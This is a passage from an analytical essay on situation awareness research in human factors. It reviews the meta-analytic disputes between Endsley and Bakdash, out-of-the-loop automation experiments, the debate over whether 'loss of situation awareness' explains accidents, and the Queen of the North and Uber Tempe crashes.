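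Endsley's reason was that "not all SA is relevant to all performance measures". This is true, since a driver who knows exactly what is happening behind the car may be no better at staying in lane. But she used the results to decide which pairs of measures were relevant, counting a correlation if it was significant and treating it as irrelevant if it wasn't.

This inflates the average because only a large correlation can be significant in a small study. A result is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. The typical study in the set had 24 participants, and at that size a positive correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant.

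In an invented example, the true correlation is 0.29 and five teams each test 24 people. By chance, they get 0.05, 0.20, 0.29, 0.38 and 0.53. The average of all five is the true 0.29, but only the last two are significant, and they average about 0.46. Endsley also accepted results that narrowly missed significance, which lowers the cutoff to about 0.27 and adds the third team's result, but the average is still 0.40. When only results above a cutoff are averaged, the average can never fall below that cutoff, even if the true correlation is zero.

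The real data showed much the same pattern. Bakdash and colleagues found a mean of 0.29 when they included all 241 correlations from the 38 papers, compared with 0.46 after the filter removed 124 of them. They estimated that 92% of the effects were below 0.46, so a correlation as strong as Endsley's average was unusual.

Even 0.29 may be too high. In 14 of the papers, researchers had clearly tested another 139 correlations but gave no figures for them, typically because they were not significant. Some of the reported results were also less reliable than they looked, because ten papers treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people. One of these papers counted measurements from ten participants as 54 independent data points.

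Bakdash and colleagues also criticised the way Endsley scored each paper. She gave it full marks if any SA measure predicted any performance measure. With 24 participants and a true correlation of 0.29, a single test has a 41% chance of being significant. But papers in the set typically reported three correlations, and the chance that at least one of the three is significant is

1 − (1 − 0.41)³ = 0.79.

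So a paper has nearly a four in five chance of full marks even though each of its tests will probably fail.

Bakdash and colleagues point out that the same rule affects the sensitivity figures, though they didn't reanalyse them. SAGAT's detailed questions give researchers many chances to find a difference. If a researcher compares two identical displays on 12 independent questions, the chance that at least one question shows a "significant" difference is 46%. Some of the 94% may therefore be false positives, but it's hard to say how much without going back to the individual studies.

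The 2020 critique reused Endsley's list of papers, so it could show the effect of filtering but not what the whole literature contains. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) examined the wider literature in a systematic meta-analysis of 678 effects from 77 papers, covering ten measures of SA. The mean correlation with performance was 0.26, and the plausible range for individual effects was −0.15 to 0.60. An early version, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues' *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance* (2020), found a mean correlation of 0.24 from 492 effects, so the extra data hardly changed the average.

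In an argument about whether ergonomics was in decline, Joost de Winter and Yke Bauke Eisma cited Bakdash's work as evidence that some of the field's central ideas were invalid. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025) replied in *Human factors and ergonomics* that Bakdash and colleagues had ignored the theory, which implies that particular aspects of SA should predict particular aspects of performance. They also repeated that 89% of studies that used objective measures found them predictive, with a mean correlation of 0.46. They did not respond to the point about filtering.

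Their argument about relevance has some merit. Averaging the correlations between every SA question and every performance score dilutes the relevant pairs with irrelevant ones. But researchers must choose the relevant pairs before seeing the results. For example, a team could predict that knowing whether the truck is stationary will shorten braking time, and include that correlation however it turns out. Endsley could well be right that carefully matched pairs would have an average correlation above 0.26. Keeping only the statistically significant correlations can't show this, because it would produce a high average whether or not she is right.

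Endsley's 89% success rate is also weak evidence of how well situation awareness predicts performance. By the formula above, a paper with four independent tests would have an 88% chance of at least one success even if the true correlation were only 0.29. Endsley's success rate and Bakdash's modest correlation could therefore easily describe the same studies.

Two newer reviews do not change the overall conclusion much. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis in *Ergonomics*, pooled 265 effects from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and found a moderate positive association between SA and performance. Of the seven factors it examined that might influence SA, task type had the strongest association with it, which is a reason to be careful about applying an average from one kind of work to another.

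*Measuring Situation Awareness* reviews 38 measurement tools, including rating scales that trained observers use, mostly in hospitals. The reviewers found little evidence that most of the tools are valid or reliable. They recommend SAGAT as current best practice, but note that the case for its validity comes from reviews by Endsley, who invented it. They think this matters less because her reviews draw on more than 200 studies by many researchers. That is a fair point about the data, but the dispute with Bakdash is about how she combined the results.

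### What a correlation of 0.26 means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for. With a correlation of 0.26, situation awareness scores account for about 7% of the variation in performance, leaving 93% to other factors, including skill, decisions, luck and measurement error. With a correlation of 0.46, they would account for 21%.

If SA and performance scores follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.26 means that about 58% of operators in the top half on SA would also be in the top half on performance. With no relationship it would be 50%, and with a correlation of 0.46 about 65%. A safety manager might still find 58% useful, but it's a poor basis for judging any individual operator.

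The correlation of 0.26 is between test scores and performance. Awareness itself may be more closely linked to performance, because unreliable tests weaken correlations. When researchers gave SAGAT to nursing students, its internal consistency (how well the questions agree with one another) was between 0.37 and 0.72, where 1 would be perfect. If SA tests in general had a reliability of 0.5, and the performance scores contained no error, a correlation of 0.26 between scores would imply one of about 0.37 between awareness and performance (0.26 divided by the square root of 0.5). But there is too little evidence on reliability to make this correction with much confidence.

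The wide range matters at least as much as the average. At a correlation of 0.60, an SA score would be quite a useful predictor, while at −0.15, people with better scores would tend to perform slightly worse. Bakdash and colleagues could not explain most of this variation. A designer therefore can't assume a test that predicted performance in one simulator will predict it in another.

### Correlation and cause

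Suppose drivers who score well on SAGAT do hit the truck less often. Their awareness may have helped them avoid it, but they may also have been better rested or more experienced, which would improve both their SAGAT scores and their driving. Good driving can also improve awareness, because a driver who keeps a long gap to the van has more time to look around.

A weak correlation between SA and performance doesn't rule out a causal link. In an easy scenario nearly everyone does well, whatever they know, so there is little variation in performance to predict. Endsley's theory also allows for well-informed people who act badly, so it predicts only what *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* calls a "probabilistic link". But the theory doesn't specify how strong the link should be, so correlations of 0.26 and 0.46 are both compatible with it. Bakdash and colleagues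 think the lower figure is reason enough to consider revising theories that treat SA as critical to performance, though someone who expected SA to help only a little would have no reason to change their mind.

Even if the whole correlation of 0.26 were causal, designers and trainers who raised SA by one standard deviation would raise performance by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. That is a large improvement in SA, enough to move an average operator ahead of about 84% of their peers. The effect on performance could be larger if the test is unreliable, or smaller if part of the correlation comes from skill or alertness.

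Experiments can better test whether awareness improves performance. A researcher could give half the drivers, chosen at random, a display that marks any obstacle the automation has failed to detect. If those drivers score higher on SAGAT and also hit the truck less often, the display works. But the mark might act as an alarm that makes people brake before they have understood anything. To check, the researcher could add a third group that hears only a beep. If drivers in that group brake just as well but can't answer the questions about the truck, then something other than the kind of awareness SAGAT measures prevented the collisions.

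## Why do people lose track when a machine does the work?

Researchers can also vary how much of a job a machine does and measure the effect on people's awareness and performance. Most of these experiments concern the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have been supervising a machine tend to respond later, or less well, when it fails than people who were doing the job by hand. The problem has five main explanations, which call for different remedies. For example, a break may help a driver who has lost concentration, but not one who misunderstands the cruise control.

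### Five explanations

One explanation is that people are bad at vigilance, or watching for rare events. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe the monitor's job as scanning many indicators and doing nothing until one goes wrong. In laboratory tests since the 1940s, people doing this kind of task have usually started to miss more signals within about half an hour.

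Over-reliance, also called complacency, can affect someone who is wide awake. The driver stops checking the road and turns to something else because the car has always driven safely. The Northwest crew that took off from Detroit without setting the flaps had an alarm to warn them of that mistake. Kaber and Endsley write that the crew relied on the alarm, which failed.

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published experiments that help distinguish over-reliance on automation from poor vigilance. Participants often missed failures of an automated engine monitor when they also had two manual tasks, but rarely when watching the monitor was their only task. Boredom doesn't explain this well, because it should have made the people with only one task do worse.

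Automation can also remove the feedback that tells people something is wrong. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific that gradually lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot didn't notice until the autopilot could no longer compensate and the aircraft fell thousands of feet. Concentrating harder would have helped only if the pilot had been looking at the engine instruments.

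Endsley has particularly emphasized a fourth explanation, passive processing. People who only watch may understand less of what they see because they don't have to use it to make decisions. Similarly, a passenger who has been driven to the same house several times may have seen every turn and still not know the way.

The last explanation is mode confusion, which can happen to people who are busy and attentive. In a chapter of *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems*, edited by Gilson, Garland and Koonce, Sarter and Woods describe an airliner that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude, apparently without realising that the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Because it was that close, the selection also switched the automation to open descent, a mode in which the engines idled and the altitude limits programmed earlier no longer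 applied. The crew discovered this 10 seconds before impact.

Sarter and Woods also had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated trip that included an aborted take-off. Thirteen of them didn't realise that the automatic throttle was controlling thrust, so they didn't disconnect it. Two of the 13 could describe the mode settings correctly afterwards, which means they had the knowledge but hadn't used it. Only four of the 20 managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of those four said he had just been following standard procedure.

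An aborted take-off lasts only seconds and keeps a pilot busy, so boredom and passivity are poor explanations for these errors. Sarter and Woods blame gaps in the pilots' mental models and displays that made the active mode hard to see. On one display, a descent of 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as one at an angle of 2.5 degrees.

Accidents often involve several of these mechanisms. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley discusses a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew entered "R" for a beacon called Rozo, but in the aircraft's database "R" meant Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned away from Cali, and the busy crew took more than a minute to notice. They then spent several minutes working out what had happened and turning back, and kept descending with no terrain heights on their navigation display. Over-reliance, missing information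 and confusion about the automation all fit this accident, so we can't tell from it which mattered most.

### The expert system that failed

Endsley and Esin Kiris ran an experiment in 1995 that gives better evidence. Participants made route decisions for a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make a decision. The help had five levels, from none to full automation. Then the system failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

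People who had been using full automation took longer to decide after the failure and had scored lower on SA. SA dropped less among people who kept more control over the decisions. The drop was at Level 2 (comprehension). At Level 1 (perception), participants did about as well with automation as without it, so they were looking at the information but understood less of what it meant for the journey.

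This counts against poor vigilance and over-reliance as explanations, because both should reduce what people notice. Slides published by the National Academies, for instance, classify complacency as a loss of Level 1 SA, because people stop looking at what the machine is doing. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing.

However, they reached that conclusion by elimination and didn't measure passivity itself. Choosing a route is also a slow task with all the relevant facts on display. An experiment like this gives people little chance to become bored or look away, so it can't rule out either problem on a long motorway drive.

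### Which parts of a task can a machine take over?

If passivity is the problem, automating only part of a task might help. Endsley and Kaber tested this in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They divided control into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. They defined ten levels of automation, from manual control to full automation, by giving each function to the person, the computer or both.

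Thirty students played a simple simulation, which Kaber and Endsley describe in more detail. Coloured boxes of different sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds, and the students earned points by eliminating them before they arrived. The students couldn't eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times, and the student took manual control for one minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times to ask SAGAT questions.

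Automating implementation helped most when the system was working normally. Students dealt with many more boxes when the computer carried out their choices, but they recovered less well from failures than students who did some of the implementation themselves. Students recovered most slowly at two levels of automation that let them queue boxes in advance. At one of these, batch processing, the student made all the decisions and the computer only carried them out. Kaber and Endsley think these students were concentrating on future boxes and so missed what was happening at the time.

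The results for generating options were mixed. Students dealt with fewer boxes when they shared this function with the computer than when either did it alone. But fewer boxes reached the centre at some levels where the computer generated options, either alone or with the student.

Selecting an option was the only function the students could hand over to the computer without clear harm. When they did, performance hardly changed, workload fell, and comprehension of the task improved. The experiment provides little evidence about monitoring, because the person and the computer shared it at every level of automation except the two extremes.

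The improvement in comprehension is hard to explain with a simple version of the passivity theory, since these students had less to decide but understood more. One likely reason is that they had no other task, so they could spend the time they saved watching the boxes, whereas a driver might use it to read messages.

Two experiments support the idea that the division of work matters. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified targets but they controlled firing than when everything was automatic. In *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, 30 people did a similar control task while watching a gauge. The researcher varied both the level of automation and the share of time it was switched on, from none to all. The share of time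 had little effect on SA and performance compared with the level. If fading vigilance were the explanation, time spent supervising should matter, so this result counts slightly against it, though short laboratory sessions are a weak test.

### The lumberjack effect

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. They considered four stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system had a higher degree of automation if it did more of the work at any stage, or if it also took over a later stage. In the motorway scene, a car might highlight the stopped truck, warn of a collision, decide to brake, or apply the brakes.

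For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and each outcome. It is +1 if the outcome always rises as automation increases, and −1 if it always falls.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
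| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation made routine work better and easier but made failures harder to handle. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues compare this to felling trees, where taller trees fall harder.

The evidence on situation awareness is the least consistent. Five of the 11 experiments found that it fell as automation increased, four found no effect, and two found that it rose. Endsley's own experiments had opposite results, with a correlation of −0.84 in the route-planning study and +0.60 in the one with the boxes. The meta-analysis also counted some errors, such as following bad advice from the automation, as signs of poor situation awareness. Results scored this way can't also show that poor situation awareness caused those errors.

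The risk seemed to increase sharply when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. Onnasch and her colleagues suggest that choosing actions themselves helps people stay aware, and they advise designers to leave people some part in choosing and carrying out actions if manual recovery matters.

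The advice is sensible, but the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, and both came from researchers who also worked on the meta-analysis. Endsley and Kaber's experiment also points the other way, since selecting an option was the function their students could most safely give up. The case for keeping people involved in carrying out actions is therefore stronger than the case for involving them in choosing.

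### Does it happen in a real control room?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear power plants, doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they note that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students. In those four, more automation improved routine performance once, made it worse once, and made no difference twice. Three of the four also measured SA, and none found a loss.

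These four experiments are weak evidence against the effect, though. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after the automation had failed, and it found no difference. Two of the others were very small, one with six participants in total and the other with three in each condition.

Jamieson and Skraaning were responding to David Kaber, who had conceded that experiments on levels of automation gave inconsistent results. By their account, Kaber wanted to make the levels more detailed and to keep using them because they are convenient and designers have nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning think the concept is probably faulty. They cite several airlines that wrote policies around fixed levels of automation and later dropped them, because pilots switch features on and off independently and the combinations don't form a single scale.

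In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning tested the lumberjack effect in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. Eight crews of professional operators used computerised procedures at four degrees of automation. In each scenario a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another valve to compensate. The degree of automation made no significant difference to how quickly or how well they did this. Situation awareness scores rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

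Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, because the valve had failed, not the automation. They wanted a test in which the computerised procedures disappeared or gave wrong instructions. That distinction may matter for the theory, but it matters less for the job, since supervisors often have to deal with faults outside the automation that it can't handle. The stuck valve, for example, stopped the automated procedure from continuing.

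Their objection to the SA measure is stronger. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open.

They also note that the operators reported feeling more out of the loop at higher degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight because performance hadn't suffered. Self-ratings are poor evidence of what people know, so these reports don't settle the question.

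With only eight crews, the study could also have missed a real effect. Jamieson and Skraaning answered in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) with data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time or task performance. This makes a large effect less likely in that control room. But the study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show whether better routine work came with worse recovery. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces.

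Even if nuclear operators don't lose track when a machine does the work, other supervisors may. The operators had professional training, written procedures and colleagues in the same room. A person alone in a partially automated car has none of these, and in that respect is probably more like the students in the laboratory.

### The automation conundrum

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley described the automation conundrum. The more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its supervisors are to know what is going on and be able to take over when necessary. Reliable automation gives people good reason to trust it and look elsewhere. It also fails less often, so they have fewer chances to correct their mental models.

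More reliable automation can be safer overall even when it makes the driver a much worse backup. Suppose a car's automation needs help once every 100 hours, and the driver fails to give it one time in ten. The car then crashes once every 1,000 hours. Engineers make the automation ten times as reliable, so it needs help once every 1,000 hours, but the driver now misses half of the failures. The car then crashes once every 2,000 hours, half as often as before. Even a driver who missed every failure would crash no more often than with the original automation.

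The conundrum does cause trouble for anyone who treats the driver's reliability as fixed. An engineer who assumed that the driver would still catch nine failures in ten would predict one crash every 10,000 hours, and there would be five times as many. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has a general formula for how quickly people get worse as automation gets better.)

The conundrum also combines two claims that rest on different evidence. The experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis varied how much of the task the machine did, so they are relevant to the claim that more automation makes people worse at taking over. The claim about reliability depends more on research into over-reliance.

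### What acting adds

If passive processing is a large part of the problem, acting must support awareness in a way that watching doesn't. Endsley can explain this within her model. People who have to act also have to work out what they are seeing and what will happen next, and that mental work produces SA.

Flach takes an ecological approach, which suggests a different explanation: drivers perceive the road partly through the feedback they get from steering.

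The students who used batch processing made every decision but still recovered slowly when they had to act. This suggests that mental work isn't enough to keep someone in the loop. Endsley could reply that they were doing the wrong mental work, since they were thinking about boxes they had yet to deal with rather than the current state of the screen.

A driving experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. One group of drivers could call out every correction they would make while the car steers itself, so they keep judging the road without controlling the car. If they took over as well as drivers who had been steering by hand, Endsley's explanation would be enough. If they did worse, at least some of a driver's awareness would seem to depend on having control.

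## Is "loss of situation awareness" a cause of accidents or only a description?

Accident investigators work backwards from an accident, whereas laboratory researchers can switch automation on and off and compare the results. Investigators have often concluded that a crew or driver had lost situation awareness. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* (Salas, Prince and colleagues) cites a review of more than 200 aviation mishaps that found lack of situation awareness to be the leading causal factor. Flach objects that such a finding may only describe the accidents in different words.

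### Flach's circle

Suppose the partially automated car hits the stationary truck, and nobody knows what the driver was looking at. The reasoning that Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, warned against would go like this:

1. The car hit the truck, and the driver hadn't braked.
2. Drivers who know what is going on brake for a stopped truck, so the investigator infers that this driver had lost SA.
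3. Someone asks why the driver didn't brake, and the investigator answers that the driver had lost SA.
4. The only evidence for the lost SA is that the driver didn't brake. The answer therefore amounts to saying that the driver didn't brake because the driver didn't brake.

The investigation may stop at step 3 because the answer there sounds like progress. But the driver might have been reading a message, thought the truck was moving, or seen it and pressed the wrong pedal. These mistakes need different remedies, and pressing the wrong pedal isn't a failure of SA. Flach wrote that SA, as a causal explanation, is "a simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer" that will end up as an obstacle to research.

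He based the argument on a distinction by Benton Underwood, an American experimental psychologist who sorted psychology's concepts into levels in 1957. (These levels are unrelated to Endsley's three levels of SA.) In Underwood's scheme, a Level 2 concept names a phenomenon, and a Level 3 concept names something that causes it. People make a mistake when they use one word for both without new evidence. "Insomnia", for example, is a good name for regularly sleeping badly, but saying that a man sleeps badly because he has insomnia explains nothing. Finding that he drank six coffees a day would help explain his poor sleep.

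Flach accepts SA as a description of a phenomenon. He thinks it draws attention to how a person and their environment together determine what matters, and to how closely perception, decision and action depend on one another in a closed control loop. He wants researchers who notice the phenomenon to then investigate how a system's design produces good or bad performance.

Scientists can infer a cause from its effects without reasoning in a circle. Gregor Mendel inferred hereditary factors he had never seen from the proportions of traits in his pea plants. He could also use those factors to predict the proportions in crosses he hadn't made yet, so the results could have proved him wrong. An investigator who infers lost SA from a single crash doesn't test the inference in this way, and almost any mistake the driver made would have supported the same conclusion.

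### Can an abstraction cause a crash?

Charles Billings, a doctor who had helped set up NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, took Flach's side at a conference in 1995. He found the concept of SA "too neat, too holistic and too seductive". In the commentary that opens the conference proceedings, Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), he wrote that SA is an abstraction, and that a deficient abstraction doesn't cause anything. Faulty spatial perception, diverted attention, or too little time to get the necessary data might cause an accident. SA covers all of these, so an investigator who blames it has said only that something went wrong inside a black box.

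Taken literally, Billings's argument that an abstraction can't cause anything would rule out many ordinary causes. Traffic is an abstraction too, and it makes people late. A driver who doesn't know that the truck ahead has stopped is unlikely to brake for it, so missing knowledge can help cause a crash. Billings also says that nobody can measure an abstraction, but then says that researchers can evaluate an operator's state of awareness. His advice is better than his argument. Investigators should name the particular thing the person didn't know and then find out why.

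Billings also found SA useful as a description, and borrowed the psychologist Richard Pew's distinction between ideal, attainable and actual SA. Ideal SA includes everything relevant to the situation, as experts might list it at leisure or even after the event. Attainable SA is as much of this as a person could realistically get from the information available, and actual SA is what the person has.

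If experienced operators consistently know less than they could, Billings suspects that the displays present the information badly or that nobody has taught operators how to find and interpret it. If even a perfect observer couldn't have known enough, the information was missing, perhaps because the designer never thought anyone would need it or deliberately withheld it to stop operators "mucking about" with the system. In the truck example, a driver who ignores a clear warning has fallen short of attainable SA, while one whose dashboard can't show that the radar has discarded the truck has fallen short only of the ideal.

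### Measuring awareness before the outcome

Endsley answers the charge of circularity mainly by arguing that researchers can measure SA separately from performance. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) defended the concept similarly in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, and his co-authors David Woods and Erik Hollnagel had called SA a "folk model", a commonsense explanation without scientific standing. Parasuraman and his colleagues replied that SA is distinct from performance, that researchers can measure it through behaviour, physiology and self-ratings, and that claims about it are falsifiable.

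This reply breaks Flach's circle. Suppose a researcher freezes the simulator just after the truck comes into view, and the driver wrongly answers that the vehicle ahead is moving. After the simulation resumes, the car hits the truck. The researcher had evidence of the driver's misunderstanding before the crash, and would still have it if the car had stopped in time. The prediction that drivers who answer wrongly will brake less well than the rest could also have failed.

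But a measure that predicts crashes doesn't necessarily identify their cause, and neither do the correlations between SA and performance. Researchers would still need an experiment that changes only what drivers know. They would also have to identify which piece of knowledge made the difference, because a total score over a dozen questions combines separate pieces of knowledge in the way Billings criticized.

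Even if losing SA were proven to cause crashes, the inference in step 2 would still be invalid. Suppose that 1,000 drivers meet the stopped truck and 100 of them don't realise it has stopped. Twenty of those 100 hit it, and so do 18 of the 900 who do realise. Those 18 brake too gently, press the wrong pedal or wait too long for the car to brake for them. Failing to realise would then make a crash ten times as likely (20% against 2%). Yet 18 of the 38 drivers who crashed knew the truck had stopped, so an investigator who inferred lost SA from every crash would be wrong 47% of the time.

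The review of 200 mishaps has the same problem, unless the analysts had separate evidence of what each crew knew. It also leaves out crews who were just as badly informed but landed safely, so it can't be used to work out how much being badly informed raises the risk of an accident.

### Who gets the blame

*The danger of losing situation awareness* (Dekker, 2015) extends the argument from research to courts and inquests. Dekker thinks that "loss of situation awareness" is only the difference between what a person knew at the time and what an investigator knows now. After an accident, anyone can pick out the few facts that turned out to matter and show that the person missed one of them. In one of his examples, a coroner found that the crew of an American jet had lost situational awareness when they bombed the wrong village in Afghanistan in 2007, killing three British soldiers.

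Dekker fears that the description will become a duty, so that anyone who lacked awareness was negligent. He illustrates this with an invented cross-examination, in which a lawyer reads a doctor a sentence from a real article on anaesthesia that Endsley co-wrote. The sentence says that accurate SA is integral to treating patients well. The doctor agrees, but also admits to not knowing that a combination of drugs had harmed this patient 18 years earlier in another state. When the lawyer combines the two admissions, the doctor has no answer.

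The trap works because nobody in the scene asks whether the doctor could have known about the old reaction. Applying Pew's distinction means asking that question. If the reaction wasn't in the patient's notes, the doctor may have had all the awareness that was attainable, and the fault lies with the records. The concept can therefore be used to defend a practitioner as well as to accuse one, though Dekker could fairly reply that a prosecutor has no reason to bring that up.

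Endsley wrote a rejoinder for the same issue of the journal. Its editors, Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), report in *Situation awareness* her argument that SA is a valid and distinct concept that helps diagnose how to improve a system's design, and that using it doesn't imply blaming the operator. Her analysis of the USS Vincennes supports this argument, because locating the crew's error in their SA drew attention to the information they had been given. Her error categories support it less consistently. "Data not available" points to the designer, but "not monitoring or observing available data" seems to blame the pilot unless someone asks why the pilot was looking elsewhere.

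Paul Salmon, Guy Walker and Neville Stanton accept nearly all of Dekker's complaint but want to keep the concept. In *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015), they argue that systems, not people, lose SA. Their example is a 2007 collision at a level crossing near Kerang, Australia, where a truck driver didn't respond to the warning lights. Eleven train passengers died, and a jury later acquitted the driver. The driver had used the crossing every week for seven years without meeting a train. Near misses there had not led to action, a risk assessment had ranked the crossing as a low priority for barriers, and features of the site hid the approaching train.

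These facts explain a good deal, but saying that the system lost SA adds nothing to the explanation. One could repeat Flach's four steps with "the system" in place of "the driver". The Kerang analysis is better than a verdict of lost awareness because Salmon and colleagues traced particular pieces of information and found where each had stopped.

Some working investigators defend the term because pilots and controllers already use it and so recognize immediately what kind of problem a report is about to discuss. Used this way, SA only describes the problem, and Flach would presumably not object as long as the report then explains it.

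### The *Queen of the North*

The Canadian ferry *Queen of the North* left Prince Rupert, British Columbia, on the evening of 21 March 2006 with 101 people aboard. Soon after midnight it was on autopilot. The fourth officer, Karl Lilgert, was in charge of the bridge, and only a quartermaster was there with him. The ship should have turned to port at the headland Sainty Point. It continued straight for about 14 minutes at 17.5 knots, covering roughly four nautical miles, and struck Gil Island. It sank just over an hour later, and two passengers were never found.

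According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine Investigation Report M06W0052*, in the few minutes before the turn, the two people on the bridge were having a personal conversation, a squall reduced visibility, and the radar lost track of a fishing vessel ahead. The Board thinks these distractions led Lilgert to skip the order to turn and then believe he had given it. On the course he believed the ship was following, the next turn was 27 minutes away across deep, open water.

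If the Board is right, a specific false belief explains why nobody changed course. The Board had no recording from the bridge, so it inferred the belief from Lilgert's actions and from research on how interruptions make people miss a step in a routine. This is partly the kind of inference Flach distrusts, but the explanation is more informative than "he lost SA" because it identifies what Lilgert got wrong and how that could have happened.

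The false belief doesn't explain why the mistake lasted for 14 minutes. Much of the explanation for that lies in the equipment and the way the company ran the ship:

- Officers found the electronic chart too bright at night, so the ship had a dimmer knob, and Lilgert had turned the display down until it was unreadable.
- The chart software's alarm sounds were off, and someone had switched off the alarm for straying from the planned track.
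- The alarm for nearby dangers didn't work with the type of chart on the screen.
- The bridge lacked a third, properly certified person who might have noticed the missed turn.
- When Lilgert finally ordered a change to hand-steering, the quartermaster didn't know how to work the switch at the forward steering station.

The evidence is stronger for the alarm settings than for Lilgert's beliefs, because investigators recovered the chart computer from the wreck, 430 metres down. But the equipment doesn't explain everything. The squall had passed, the radar was working, and the Board lists basic practices that the two on the bridge neglected, such as keeping an effective lookout and plotting the ship's position. In Pew's terms, their actual awareness was far below what they could have attained, even with the alarms silent.

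The Transportation Safety Board of Canada used the disputed phrase when it found that unsafe navigation practices "contributed to the loss of situational awareness by the bridge team". Here the loss is a result, and the practices are the explanation for it. The Board also admitted that it couldn't say why Lilgert failed to notice the wrong course for so long. An investigator who treated lost SA as a cause could have given it as the reason and learned nothing. Professional Mariner quotes the Board's chair, Wendy Tadros, as saying that "the system failed that night in two significant ways".

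The criminal case concentrated on Lilgert, whom a jury convicted of two counts of criminal negligence causing death. In *R. v. Lilgert* (2013), the judge sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeal court upheld the conviction, and in May 2015 the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear a further appeal.

Dekker mentions a case in which the prosecution argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and had therefore been criminally negligent in an accident that killed two people. He doesn't name the case, but the description fits Lilgert's. The prosecution hardly needed the phrase. It argued that Lilgert missed the turn because he was distracted by the quartermaster, his former lover, according to The Canadian Press' *Guilty Verdict In Fatal B.C. Ferry Sinking Upheld By Appeal Court* (2014). Mack, in *Mack's Criminal Law Bulletin*, notes that the ship's electronic record showed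 up to 14 minutes without any "meaningful navigation of the vessel". The jury had to decide whether Lilgert's conduct departed markedly and substantially from that of a reasonable person, which it could do without any theory of awareness.

A mistaken belief could even have helped the defence. Lilgert testified that he had ordered a course change, and his lawyers argued on appeal that the jury should have considered whether he had made an honest mistake of fact. The appeal court answered that the trial judge had already told jurors to acquit him if they believed his account. Dekker is right that lawyers can turn missing awareness into a breach of duty, but this case is poor evidence that Lilgert went to prison because of the concept of SA.

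### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself at 45 miles per hour, with one operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

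The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber's design allowed. Uber relied on the operator to deal with such emergencies. The operator looked up about one second before impact, when the car was about 20 metres away, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it hit Herzberg.

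After the crash, the operator told NTSB investigators that she had been monitoring the self-driving system's interface and hadn't been using either of her phones. The NTSB concluded otherwise in its final report. A camera inside the car showed her looking for long periods towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her personal phone at the start of the trip. The NTSB found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been paying attention.

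This reasoning isn't circular, because the video would show the operator looking down even if the car had missed Herzberg. The video supports a specific explanation for why no human braked, and saying "the operator lost SA" instead would only make that explanation vaguer.

The NTSB came closer to the circular reasoning Flach criticised when it called the Uber operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Dekker might ask what evidence of complacency there was besides the distraction. But the experiments on over-reliance give a separate reason to expect people to look away from automation that usually works, so the finding makes sense as a claim about supervisors in general. The finding also counts against Uber, which could have anticipated the problem. The NTSB found that the company had neither adequately recognised the risk nor developed effective measures against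 it.

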